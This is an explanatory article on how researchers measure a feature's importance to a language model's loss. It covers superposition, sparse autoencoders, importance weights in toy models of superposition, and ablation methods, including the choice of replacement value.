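# Measuring how much individual features matter to a trained network's loss

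## Features, dictionaries and the loss of a language model

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. It computes these probabilities through many layers of arithmetic. At each layer, the network represents the text so far as a list of *n* numbers, the *activations*, which can be treated as an arrow in a space of *n* dimensions. Much research on the insides of these networks assumes that each arrow is a sum of simpler arrows, one for each property of the text that the network represents, such as the text being in French or the subject of the sentence being plural. Researchers call such a property a *feature*. How much a feature matters to the network's performance is a separate question from whether the network represents it, and the answer depends on the method of measurement.

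### Features as directions

The vocabulary comes largely from Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, who call a representation linear when each feature has its own direction. If feature $i$ has value $f_i$ and direction $w_i$, the activations are

$$x = f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + f_3 w_3 + \dots$$

The best-known evidence that networks represent features linearly is arithmetic on word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a vector close to "queen". The features may be complicated functions of the text; only the step from feature values to activations has to be linear. There is no agreed definition of "feature". Elhage and colleagues consider three definitions without committing to one, while Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, count any subspace of a representation as a feature and leave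 its meaning to be determined by experiment.

The obvious directions to try are the individual neurons, the single numbers in the list. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so most researchers looked for other directions. The case for doing so is now somewhat weaker, because Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that the neurons of a model's feed-forward layers are as sparse a set of units as the learned dictionaries described below.

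### Superposition and interference

A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to one another. A network that represents more than *n* features has to let some of their directions overlap, and this arrangement is *superposition*. Its price is *interference*: an attempt to read one feature also picks up part of any other active feature whose direction overlaps with it. For directions of length 1, the readout of feature $i$ is

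$$w_i \cdot x = f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} f_j \,(w_i \cdot w_j),$$

where the sum on the right is the interference.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of three features represented by arrows of length 1 in a plane, 120 degrees apart. The dot product of any two arrows is −1/2, so when only the first feature is present, with value 1, the three readouts are 1, −1/2 and −1/2. A ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, removes this interference, so the plane can store three features without error as long as only one is present at a time. When the first two features are both present with value 1, the readouts are 1/2, 1/2 and −1, and each of the two features comes back at half its true value. If all three are present equally, the arrows cancel, and no decoder can tell that input from an empty one.

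Superposition therefore relies on features rarely occurring together. If each of the three features is present on one input in a hundred, independently of the others, two or more occur together on about 3 inputs in 10,000.

A neuron that responds to many things is weaker evidence of superposition than it looks. If two features lie at right angles, each on its own neuron, and their directions are both rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron then responds to both features. Shi and colleagues point out that the directions still do not overlap.

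### How a sparse autoencoder splits an activation

In a toy network the experimenter invents the features and can read their directions off the weights. In a language model both are unknown. The usual tool for estimating them is the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small second network that rebuilds the activations of the first from a dictionary of directions, using few of them at a time. It writes an activation as

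$$x = z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + \dots + z_m d_m + b + e(x).$$

An encoder computes the numbers $z_j$ from $x$, usually by one matrix multiplication followed by a step that sets most of them to zero. The $d_j$ are the dictionary's directions, which make up the decoder, and $b$ is a constant. Each activation $z_j$ and its direction $d_j$ together form a *latent*, which contributes $z_j d_j$ to the sum. The *error term* $e(x)$ is whatever the dictionary fails to reconstruct, so the equation holds exactly however poor the dictionary is.

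Training minimises the squared length of the error plus a penalty on activity, which in the original method is a constant λ times the sum of the $z_j$. For example, let the dictionary hold the three arrows in the plane, the first pointing along (1, 0), and let the activation be (0.9, 0.1). With λ at 0.2 and no constant term, the minimum sets the first latent to 0.8 and the others to zero, leaving an error of (0.1, 0.1). Raising the first latent to 0.9 would reduce the squared error by 0.01 but increase the penalty by 0.02. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) avoid this shrinkage by dropping the penalty and keeping only the *k* largest latents on each input.

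Dictionaries for real language models can be very large. Gao and colleagues trained one with 16 million latents on GPT-4. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) released more than 400 SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, with over 30 million latents in total, and warned that many of the latents likely overlap.

In the small model studied in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024), the error term accounted for between 1 and 15% of the variance of the activations. Deleting it from the residual stream, the running total that each layer takes as input and adds to, severely disrupted the model. Experiments that test a single latent therefore keep the error in place. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses a typical procedure. It computes $e(x)$ on the original input and holds it fixed, so that the model with its SAE inserted gives exactly its old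 outputs, and then sets one latent to zero. Any change in the output then comes from the latent and not from the dictionary's general inaccuracy.

### Why a latent is only an estimate of a feature

Older papers use "feature" for both the dictionary's units and whatever the network represents. Lieberum and colleagues call the units "latents" to distinguish the two.

If two features always occur together in the data, their directions appear only as a sum. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that reconstruction cannot reliably separate them without further assumptions.

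The sparsity penalty actively pushes a dictionary away from the network's own features. Suppose a network has one direction for numbers and another, at right angles, for dates, and that every date is also a number. A dictionary that copied the two features would use two latents on every date, at a penalty of 2. A dictionary can lower the penalty by giving the date latent a direction that is the sum of both and switching the number latent off whenever a date appears. The reconstruction is just as exact, and the penalty falls to 1, or to about 1.41 if all directions must have length 1. Shi and colleagues set out the general form of this calculation, which is due to Chanin and colleagues. The result is called *absorption*. A latent seems to represent numbers on its strongest examples but stays off wherever a more specific latent is active instead. Deleting the number latent to measure how much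 numbers matter would therefore miss the numbers that are dates.

In *splitting*, a general feature is divided among narrower latents and has no latent of its own. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of punctuation, which may split into latents for commas, periods and question marks even though the network may use the broad category. Deleting the comma latent would then measure only part of the punctuation feature's effect on the loss.

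One way to check a dictionary is to repeat the training, but the results are mixed. Shi and colleagues report one comparison in which 94% of the latents in one dictionary had a counterpart in a second dictionary with a different random start. The test was loose, however, because it allowed the two directions to lie about 45 degrees apart. Other studies found much less agreement. Even a match in direction would not show that two latents are the same feature. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues prove in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) that two latents can share a direction and never be active together, or have exactly proportional activations while pointing at right angles to each other.

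A convincing description of a latent doesn't guarantee that the latent matters to the network. One standard score measures how well a written description predicts when the latent is active. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment in which fully trained dictionaries scored 0.90 on this measure, while dictionaries with parts frozen at, or held close to, their random starting values scored 0.87. The underlying problem is that an ordinary SAE learns from activations alone. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) train dictionaries on the network's output instead. They observe that there is only indirect reason to think an ordinary SAE's directions matter to the network.

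### Cross-entropy and KL divergence

The usual scale for how much something matters to a network is the loss that the network was trained to reduce. For a single token, the *cross-entropy loss* is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Because the logarithm is natural, the unit is the *nat*. If the text reads "The nurses are" and the model gave "are" a probability of 0.5, the loss on that token is −ln 0.5, or 0.693 nats. With a probability of 0.4, the loss would be 0.916 nats. The model's loss is the average over many tokens.

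*KL divergence* compares two sets of probabilities without asking which token was right. If $P$ holds the original model's probabilities and $Q$ those of the model after some alteration, it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_t P(t)\,\ln\frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}.$$

Suppose that only three tokens can follow "The nurses", and that an alteration shifts their probabilities like this:

| Next token | Original | Altered | Change in loss if this token comes next |
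|---|---|---|---|
| are | 0.5 | 0.4 | +0.223 nats |
| were | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| have | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.405 nats |

The KL divergence is the average of the last column weighted by the original probabilities, which is 0.5 × 0.223 − 0.2 × 0.405, or about 0.030 nats. It is zero only when the predictions are unchanged. The change in cross-entropy depends on which word comes next in the text, and here the edit lowers the loss if that word is "have". Over many tokens, such increases and decreases can cancel, so an edit may change the predictions considerably without changing the average loss. If the text followed the model's original probabilities, the average rise in cross-entropy would equal the KL divergence.

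Text is not fully predictable, so even the unaltered model has a loss well above zero, and researchers therefore report how much an alteration changes the loss. Lieberum and colleagues judge their SAEs mainly by the rise in cross-entropy when the reconstruction replaces the true activations. It is hard to say how bad a given rise is. When Gao and colleagues put their 16-million-latent reconstruction into GPT-4, the resulting loss matched that of a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute. The same reconstruction undid 98.2% of the damage that setting the activations to zero would have caused, but zeroing is so destructive that almost any reconstruction does well by comparison.

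### Observing a latent and intervening on it

One can study a latent by observing when it is active, how strongly, and what the model does at the time, or by setting it to a chosen value, letting the rest of the computation run, and seeing what changes. Joshi and colleagues take this distinction from the theory of causation. They argue that if a pattern of activations predicts that a model will refuse a request, one may conclude that refusal can be decoded from that layer's activations. This does not establish that the layer helps produce the refusal, because something earlier in the network could be causing both the pattern and the refusal.

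*Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) shows that different tests of the same latent can give very different results. It examines a published latent from a Gemma 2 model that tends to be active when a question names a film, city, song or athlete the model knows nothing about. The latent separates unknown from known names with a score of 0.745, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Adding a very large multiple of its direction raised the share of questions the model declined to answer from 33% to 79%, which suggests that the latent causes refusals, but this edit pushed the latent far beyond any value it has on ordinary text. When Che and Li instead set the latent to a high value within its normal range, at the name itself, the share changed by 1.5 percentage points, with an interval that includes zero. A similar edit along a separate "refusal" direction changed the share by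 29 points, so the method can detect effects of this kind.

The large push shows that the direction can change the behaviour, and the small one suggests that the model ordinarily makes little use of this latent to produce it. The small push doesn't prove this. Che and Li point out that when several parts of a network carry the same information, removing one of them can leave the behaviour intact.

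The size of an activation, like its timing, is an unreliable guide to its importance. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Gurnee and colleagues (2026), who split the vectors for various concepts into two parts. The smaller part held a median of 6 to 7% of the variance. Swapping it for the matching part of another concept brought the second concept into the model's top five outputs on 59% of trials, while swapping the larger part did so on 5%. The model is proprietary, and no one is known to have repeated the experiment.

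### Three senses of "matters"

In a toy model of superposition, the experimenter assigns each feature an *importance weight* in the training loss, which sets in advance how much that feature matters. A language model's loss is computed only from tokens and their probabilities, with no separate terms for features such as French or plural subjects. Researchers therefore have to measure a feature's importance, and they first have to specify what kind of importance they mean.

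A feature can matter to one prediction. Marks and colleagues compare "The teacher" with "The teachers" and take as their output measure $m$ the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is". They run the model on the first phrase, replace one internal value $a$ with the value it has on the second, and record the *indirect effect*:

$$m(x \mid \mathrm{do}(a = a')) - m(x).$$

The "do" marks an intervention. A large result means that this component strongly influences the choice of verb for this pair of phrases, but does not show how the component is used elsewhere.

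A feature can also matter to the average loss, which depends as much on how often the feature is present as on how much it lowers the loss each time. A feature that is present on one token in 10,000 and lowers the loss by 2 nats each time would lower the average loss by 0.0002 nats. A feature that is present on half of all tokens and lowers the loss by only 0.001 nats each time would lower the average by 0.0005 nats. The common feature would therefore matter more than twice as much to the average loss, even though the rare one has 2,000 times the effect on a single prediction.

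In the third sense, a feature's importance is how strongly the loss favoured representing it during training. This sense is closest to the importance weight, which multiplies a feature's error at every step and so scales the corrections that training makes. It is also the hardest to measure, because the measurements usually start from the finished network. For example, training may have rewarded some piece of information so heavily that the network ended up with two copies of it, in which case deleting either copy barely changes the loss.

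## The importance weight in toy models of superposition

Elhage and colleagues introduced the importance weight to make artificial data reflect a fact about real tasks, which is that some features reduce the loss more than others. In their example, an image classifier has to tell many breeds of dog apart. A floppy-ear detector might be among its most valuable features, while another feature might hardly improve its performance. They therefore gave each of their artificial features its own weight and trained small networks to store the features.

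### Data, network and loss

An input to the toy network is a list of $n$ feature values $f_1, \dots, f_n$. Each value is zero with probability $S$, the *sparsity*, and is otherwise drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. A feature is therefore present with probability $p = 1 - S$, its *firing probability*. In most of the experiments, all features have the same $S$ and occur independently.

The network compresses the $n$ values into a smaller number $m$ of activations and then tries to restore them:

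$$x = Wf, \qquad f' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}x + b).$$

Column $i$ of the matrix $W$ is the direction $w_i$ of feature $i$, and the network uses the same directions to write and read the features. The bias $b$ adds a constant to each readout. If a feature has no direction, its output is just the bias, which is best set to the feature's average value. For the other features, a slightly negative bias can cancel small amounts of interference. Elhage and colleagues call this the *ReLU output model* and compare it with a linear model that lacks the final ReLU.

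Training minimises the average over inputs of

$$L = \sum_i I_i\,(f_i - f_i')^2 .$$

The number $I_i$ is the *importance weight*. An error of 0.2 adds 0.04 to the loss for a feature with weight 1 and 0.004 for a feature with weight 0.1.

A formula that Elhage and colleagues adapt from earlier work on linear networks shows where the weight acts. Up to constants, the loss of the linear model is

$$\sum_i I_i\,(1 - \|w_i\|^2)^2 \;+\; \sum_{i \neq j} I_j\,(w_i \cdot w_j)^2 .$$

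The first sum falls as the network represents more features. The second is the loss from interference, weighted by the importance of feature $j$, whose readout is distorted, rather than feature $i$, which causes the error. Giving an unimportant feature a direction that overlaps with an important one therefore lowers the first sum slightly but raises the second a lot. In the linear model, the interference always outweighs the benefit of representing an extra feature, so the best solution keeps the $m$ most important features and drops the rest. The ReLU makes other solutions possible because it removes negative interference.

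### Twenty features in five dimensions

In their first experiment, Elhage and colleagues used 20 features, 5 dimensions and importance weights $I_i = 0.7^i$, so each weight is 30% smaller than the one before it. The first weight is nearly 900 times the last, and the first five make up 83% of the total. The length of $w_i$ is close to 1 if the trained network represents feature $i$ and close to 0 if it doesn't.

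When every feature is always present, the ReLU model behaves like the linear one. The five most important features each get their own orthogonal dimension, and the other fifteen get no direction, only a bias equal to their average value. As the features become sparser, the network represents more than five, at first by putting some in *antipodal pairs*, which share a dimension by pointing in exactly opposite directions. The most important features keep their own dimensions longest. At the highest sparsities, every feature is in superposition and the arrangements become more complicated. A larger version, with 80 features, 20 dimensions and weights of $0.9^i$, behaved in much the same way.

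A smaller version, with five features in two dimensions, shows the stages more clearly. When the features are dense, the two most important get one dimension each. At 80% sparsity, the four most important form two antipodal pairs and the fifth is not represented. At 90%, all five are represented, as the corners of a pentagon.

### Two features in one dimension

With many features, changing one importance weight can rearrange all the directions. Elhage and colleagues therefore also studied the smallest case with more features than dimensions, which has two features and one dimension. Feature 1 has weight 1, feature 2 has weight $I$, and both fire with probability $p$. The matrix $W$ is a pair of numbers, and there are three natural choices: $[1, 0]$ drops feature 2, $[0, 1]$ drops feature 1, and $[1, -1]$ stores both as opposite directions.

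If the network drops feature 2, it restores feature 1 perfectly and outputs a constant for feature 2. The best constant is the mean, $p/2$, and the expected squared error is then the variance of the feature. The mean square of a number spread evenly between 0 and 1 is 1/3, so the variance is $p/3 - (p/2)^2$ and the loss is

$$L_{\text{drop 2}} = I\left(\frac{p}{3} - \frac{p^2}{4}\right).$$

Dropping feature 1 costs the same without the factor $I$.

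If the network stores both features, the single activation is $f_1 - f_2$ and the two outputs are $\mathrm{ReLU}(f_1 - f_2)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(f_2 - f_1)$. A feature that is present alone comes back exactly, and the ReLU sets the other output to zero. Suppose instead that both are present, with values 0.9 and 0.4. The activation is 0.5 and the outputs are 0.5 and 0, so each output is too low by 0.4. In general both errors equal the smaller of the two values. If $t$ is the smaller of two such random numbers, its density is $2(1-t)$ and its mean square is

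$$\int_0^1 t^2 \cdot 2(1-t)\,dt = \frac{2}{3} - \frac{2}{4} = \frac{1}{6}.$$

Both features are present with probability $p^2$, which gives

$$L_{\text{both}} = \frac{p^2(1+I)}{6}.$$

Without the ReLU, each feature would disturb the other's output whenever it was present. The loss would then be $(1+I)p/3$, which is always more than the loss from dropping feature 2.

Storing both features beats dropping feature 2 when $L_{\text{both}} < L_{\text{drop 2}}$. Multiplying both sides by $12/p$ gives

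$$2p(1+I) < I(4 - 3p), \qquad\text{so}\qquad I > \frac{2p}{4-5p},$$

provided that $p$ is below 0.8. Above that, no value of $I$ is large enough. The same steps show that storing both beats dropping feature 1 when $I$ is below $(4-5p)/2p$, the reciprocal of the first limit.

| Firing probability $p$ | Drop feature 2 if $I$ is below | Drop feature 1 if $I$ is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 197.5 |
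| 0.1 | 0.057 | 17.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.24 | 4.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.667 | 1.5 |
| 0.571 | 1 | 1 |

Between the two limits, storing both features is the best of the three choices. This range is very wide when the features are rare and disappears at $p = 4/7$, or about 0.571. For larger $p$, it is best to keep only the feature with the larger weight.

### The phase diagram

Elhage and colleagues mapped these outcomes by training networks with the first feature's weight fixed at 1, varying the second's from 0.1 to 10 and the firing probability from 1 down to 0.01. At each point they trained ten networks, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest. The diagram has three regions, in which the second feature is not represented, shares the dimension with the first, or occupies it alone. A second diagram, computed from the losses of the three candidate solutions, has the same regions. By the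 formulas above, the features share the dimension at every weight from 0.1 to 10 once $p$ falls below 0.16.

Each candidate's loss changes smoothly with $I$ and $p$, but the borders are sharp because the candidate with the lowest loss switches abruptly. At $p = 0.1$, raising $I$ from 0.056 to 0.058 barely changes any of the three losses, but the best direction for feature 2 jumps from length 0 to length 1. Elhage and colleagues compare this with a first-order phase change in physics, such as the melting of ice.

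The exact position of a border depends on details unrelated to importance, such as whether the network can predict the mean of a feature that it drops. If it had to output zero instead, dropping feature 2 would add $Ip/3$ to the loss, and at $p = 0.5$ sharing would give a lower loss at weights above 0.333 instead of 0.667. Shi and colleagues raise the same caution about a version in which features are always 0 or 1. In that version, with equal weights, sharing gives a lower loss than dropping a feature and outputting zero whenever $p$ is below 1/2. Predicting the mean lowers that limit to 1/3.

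Training can also find weights other than the three candidates. The antipodal solution improves slightly if both biases are a little above zero, because the network always underestimates the larger feature when both are present. The gain is negligible for rare features and grows with $p$. In a comment published with the 2022 paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the two-feature model exactly for networks without a bias and found a further solution, in which both directions are about $1/\sqrt{2}$ with the same sign. The network then stores only the sum of the features and returns half of it for each. McGrath called this the "confused feature" regime and found it where both features are important and $p$ is high. With equal importance weights, its loss is $p/3 - p^2/4$, the same as that of a network with a bias that drops one feature. McGrath also found that in part of the diagram the best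 network weights change smoothly from one arrangement to another, which explains a blurred patch where the three regions meet.

Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, replicated the diagrams and reported in another comment that they looked quite different with other activation functions. Shi and colleagues note that, for larger numbers of features, the borders of the ReLU model are still known only from experiment, although a simplified model with a quadratic loss has an exact solution.

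### What kind of number the weight is

The experimenter sets the importance weight $I$ before training, and the trained network does not contain it. The trained weights don't determine its value either. At $p = 0.1$, for example, $[1, -1]$ is the best of the three candidates for every $I$ from 0.057 to 17.5.

The importance weight multiplies a feature's squared error at the output. This is possible because the toy network has a separate output for each feature, with a correct value to compare it against. The directions inside the network have no importance weights. When feature 1 disturbs the readout of feature 2, the resulting error adds $I$ times its square to the loss, where $I$ is the importance weight of feature 2, regardless of the weight of feature 1.

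The weight is also the same for every input. An error in the floppy-ear feature would count equally in pictures of a spaniel and a bus. In some variants of the toy model, the weight depends on the input. In *alternative models of superposition*, a blog post reporting about 30 hours of work, the loss counts errors only on features that are present, so a false reading of an absent feature does not add to the loss. The post reports that dozens of features then fit into two dimensions, though its authors say they are not confident in the findings.

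Importance is separate from firing probability. It is tempting to merge the two, since a feature that is present twice as often has twice as many chances to cause an error, and for rare features the cost of dropping one is indeed close to $Ip/3$. But the cost of sharing depends on the two quantities in a different way. If the features have firing probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, dropping feature 2 costs $I(p_2/3 - p_2^2/4)$ and storing both costs $p_1 p_2(1+I)/6$. Let feature 1 be present half the time, and consider two versions of feature 2 for which the product $I p_2$ is 0.05:

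| Feature 2 | Loss if dropped | Loss if both are stored | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $I = 1$, $p_2 = 0.05$ | 0.016 | 0.008 | store both |
| $I = 0.1$, $p_2 = 0.5$ | 0.010 | 0.046 | drop feature 2 |

The rare, heavily weighted feature is worth storing because it seldom collides with feature 1. The common, lightly weighted feature collides with feature 1 on a quarter of all inputs, and most of the resulting loss falls on feature 1. We could not tell the two cases apart using a single number that combines importance and frequency.

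The weight therefore differs from the amount by which a feature reduces the loss, even though it was introduced to reflect how useful a feature is for lowering the loss. With the weight fixed at $I = 1$, dropping feature 2 raises the loss by 0.031 at $p = 0.1$ and by 0.104, more than three times as much, at $p = 0.5$.

When the weighted error is the whole loss, only the ratios between the importance weights affect the best solution. Elhage and colleagues point out that multiplying all the weights by the same number multiplies the loss by that number and leaves the best solution unchanged. Weights of 1 and 0.5 therefore describe the same problem as weights of 10 and 5, so a single weight has no meaning on its own and no natural unit comparable to the nat. If training also penalises large entries in $W$, multiplying all the importance weights by ten makes that penalty relatively weaker and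 can change the solution.

### Equal weights and power laws in later models

Many later toy models keep the original network but set all the importance weights equal. Elhage and colleagues also did this when they studied the geometry of superposition, with 400 features in 30 dimensions. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) weights all features equally too, and gives an exact formula for the expected loss in the limit where only one feature is present at a time. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) instead gives each feature a separate importance weight in its loss, as in the original.

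A network may drop one feature and keep another that has the same importance weight. In *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) trained networks on 10,000 features with equal weights and equal firing probabilities, with an average of 50 present at a time. In narrow networks, the features split into two groups, one with directions of appreciable length and the other with directions of almost zero length. Networks represented all the features only above a certain width.

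Guo and colleagues then kept the weights equal but let each feature's firing probability fall as a power of its rank, and found that more frequent features were more likely to be represented. A small experiment in Jain's *Effects of Non-Uniform Sparsity on Superposition in Toy Models* (2024) seems to contradict this. Jain varied importance and sparsity separately for five features in two dimensions, with eight random starts for each setting, and was surprised to find that when importance was equal, the networks failed to represent the few most frequent features.

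A reader suggested in the comments that the bias might explain this. A constant can predict a feature fairly well if the feature is nearly always present. By the formula for dropping a feature, dropping one that is present on every input adds 1/12 to the loss, the same as for a feature present on a third of inputs and less than for one present on half. In Guo and colleagues' experiments every feature was rare, and in that range the added loss rises steadily with the feature's frequency. Jain objected that the frequent features did not disappear in the runs with unequal importance, and had no settled explanation.

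Other papers use "importance" to mean frequency. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) describes features as more equal in importance when their firing probabilities are more uniform. This is a reasonable simplification for a study of how loss falls with model size, but it removes the distinction between the two versions of feature 2 above. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) uses the word more broadly, describing importance as reflecting frequency, predictiveness and relevance to the task. It assumes that the importance of the feature of rank $r$ falls as $r^{-\beta}$, with $\beta$ above 1 so that the total stays finite. This power law comes from earlier theories of how loss scales, not from measurements of features.

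*Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026) uses one power law for firing probabilities and another for a separate "channel importance". This importance is part of the target, not the loss. The network has to match the output of a fixed matrix whose diagonal entries shrink with rank. The effect is similar to that of a weight in the loss, because doubling a feature's target quadruples the loss from missing it entirely.

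### The importance curve of a real model

None of these papers obtains its weights from a trained language model. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues listed as an open question whether the feature importance curve or the sparsity curve of a real model could be estimated. They wrote that, if the toy models are a good guide, these two curves are the most important properties for understanding superposition. They often imagined infinitely many features, with importance tending towards zero, and asked what the curves would have to look like for superposition to disappear in large enough models. Shi and colleagues list this second question as still open in 2026, with no general condition on the curves yet derived.

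In one sentence, the 2022 paper proposed a method for estimating the curves. Researchers would probably have to train models of different sizes, or with different amounts of regularisation (penalties that restrict what a model can learn), observe the loss and how sparsely the neurons fire, and try to infer the curves from these.

In the linear toy model this would work almost perfectly. A network with $m$ dimensions keeps the $m$ most important features, so adding a dimension lowers the loss by $I_{m+1}(p/3 - p^2/4)$. If all features have the same firing probability, the successive drops in loss are proportional to the features' importances. If the probabilities differ, each drop depends on both importance and firing probability.

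Superposition breaks the correspondence even in the two-feature network. With $p = 0.1$ and equal weights, a network with one dimension already stores both features, at a loss of 0.0033. A second dimension removes that loss by eliminating interference, without adding a feature. The drop therefore understates the value of either feature, since leaving one out would result in a loss of 0.031, about nine times as much.

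## Removing a feature and measuring the change in loss

In the two-feature toy network, we can calculate how much leaving out a feature raises the loss. The nearest equivalent in a trained language model is to delete a feature and measure how much worse the model predicts text. The idea is much older than SAEs. In *Skeletonization*, Mozer and Smolensky (1988) shrank trained networks by estimating how relevant each unit was to performance and trimming the least relevant ones. Reed and Marks's textbook *Neural Smithing* (1999) defines this relevance as the network's error with the unit removed minus its error with the unit in place. Mozer and Smolensky approximated this difference with a derivative instead of removing every unit in turn. The next section covers that approximation.

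Researchers now apply the same subtraction to the latents of a dictionary, comparing the loss with and without a latent. Removing a feature after training differs from training a network without it, because the network keeps all the weights it learned while the feature was present. A network trained without the feature could have used the free space for something else.

### The ablation effect of a latent

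Let $L(x)$ be the model's loss when the activations at the SAE's layer are $x$. The *ablation effect* of latent $j$ is

$$A_j = \mathbb{E}\big[L(x - z_j d_j) - L(x)\big],$$

where the average runs over a large sample of text. To measure it, one first runs the model normally and records the loss and the activations $x$. The encoder gives the latent's value $z_j$ at each token. One then subtracts $z_j d_j$ from $x$ wherever the latent is active, lets the later layers run on what remains, and records the new loss. A positive $A_j$ means that the latent helps the model to predict the text.

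The dictionary's error term stays in place, as in the first section. In the earlier example with three arrows in a plane, the activation was (0.9, 0.1), the first latent contributed (0.8, 0) and the error was (0.1, 0.1). Removing the latent leaves (0.1, 0.1). Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) make this edit in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*

Another version discards the error term both before and after the removal. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) compares the model running on the full reconstruction (0.8, 0) with the model running on the reconstruction minus the latent (0, 0). Comparing (0, 0) with the original (0.9, 0.1) would be a mistake, because the difference would include the dictionary's error as well as the latent. Both versions remove the same vector but from different starting points,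 and because the later layers are not linear, the two changes in loss can differ. The second version also measures the latent's effect in a model that the reconstruction has already made slightly worse.

### Averaging over all tokens or over active tokens

Subtracting an inactive latent changes nothing. If the latent is active on a fraction $p_j$ of tokens, and $A_j^{\text{active}}$ is the total change in loss divided by the number of active tokens, then

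$$A_j = p_j\,A_j^{\text{active}}.$$

The two averages can rank the same latents in opposite orders, as with the two features compared in the first section. The feature present on one token in 10,000 ranks first by average effect per active token, while the feature present on half of all tokens ranks first by average effect over all tokens. In published rankings, Cho and colleagues average over active positions only, while Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, average over every prediction.

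Rare latents are also harder to measure. Delisle and Tan rank latents on about 33,000 tokens, where a latent active on one token in 10,000 would appear about three times. Cho and colleagues use about 524,000 tokens and drop any latent active at fewer than five positions.

The measured effect of removing a latent also depends on where in the text it is removed. *Indirect object identification* is a standard test in which the model must complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with the right name. An early version of the experiment in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) removed latents only at the last position, where the model gives its answer. Of the top 100 latents, 98 were inactive there because they act mainly at the names, earlier in the sentence, so their measured effect was zero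 by construction. A later version removed each latent at the positions where it was active.

The example also shows why $A_j^{\text{active}}$ has to include the change in loss on later tokens, since the model's predictions of those tokens can depend on the edited position. Gao and colleagues removed single latents in GPT-2 small and measured, across 16 tokens, how widely the change spread over the *logits*, the scores that the model turns into probabilities. By this measure, the effect covered 10 to 14% of the possible next tokens, compared with 60% when they removed one of the layer's own coordinates.

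An average can also hide large differences between contexts. Hoang and colleagues removed individual latents from Gemma-2-2B, each in many contexts, and compared the resulting changes in the logits. Few latents pushed the logits in the same direction every time. Latents that support copying or rule-following had especially varied effects, as one would expect if the word to be copied changes each time. A latent can have a small average effect because it does little, or because it helps on some tokens and hurts on others.

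### What to put in the latent's place

Researchers can remove a latent by setting it to zero, or by replacing its value with its average, its value on a randomly chosen input, or whichever constant increases the loss least. To see how much the choice can matter, suppose that the later layers have to output a latent's value and that the loss is the squared error. One latent is 1 on a tenth of tokens and 0 otherwise. Another is 10 on half of the tokens and 12 on the other half.

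| Replacement | Question it answers | Loss, rare latent | Loss, always-active latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | What if this contribution disappears? | 0.10 | 122 |
| Mean | What if the model has only the usual value? | 0.09 | 1 |
| Resampled value | What if the value belongs to another input? | 0.18 | 2 |
| Best constant | How well could the model do without knowing the value? | 0.09 | 1 |

For the rare latent, zero is the normal state, and choosing between zero and the mean changes the result by no more than a factor of two. For the always-active latent, zeroing mostly measures how far its values lie from zero, although only the difference between 10 and 12 carries information about the input. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) gives the same reason for preferring the mean when removing whole attention heads or feed-forward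 blocks. Zeroing even an irrelevant component can push later layers into states they do not normally encounter. In the paper's experiments, a reduced model needed more components to perform well when the missing ones were set to zero.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways that replacing a component can raise the loss. *Deletion* removes information about the input, while *spoofing* inserts false information, so that the model treats the input as a different one or ends up in a state that no input would produce. They argue that importance should measure only deletion, so they replace the component with the constant $a^*$ that gives the lowest expected loss.

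No other uninformative replacement has a lower expected loss than the optimal constant $a^*$. To see this, let $g(a)$ be the expected loss with the component fixed at $a$. If a method draws its replacement at random, independently of the input, its expected loss is an average of $g(a)$ over the values drawn, which cannot be lower than the minimum, $g(a^*)$. This applies to zero, mean and resampled replacement, so any loss they add beyond that of the optimal constant is due to spoofing. For squared error, the optimal constant is the mean, and using it raises the loss by the variance, which is also the increase when the toy network drops a feature. In a deep network there is no formula for $a^*$, so Li and Janson search for it by gradient descent, starting from the mean.

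Li and Janson tested the replacements on the attention heads and feed-forward blocks of GPT-2 small, using the task with Mary and John and measuring the loss against the intact model's own predictions. For the median component, the optimal constant raised the loss 11.1% as much as zero did, 33.0% as much as the mean did and 17.7% as much as a resampled value did. By their account, most of what the usual methods measure on this task is therefore spoofing. These components are much larger than SAE latents and are rarely at zero, so the gap between the optimal constant and the other replacements is probably smaller for latents that are usually off.

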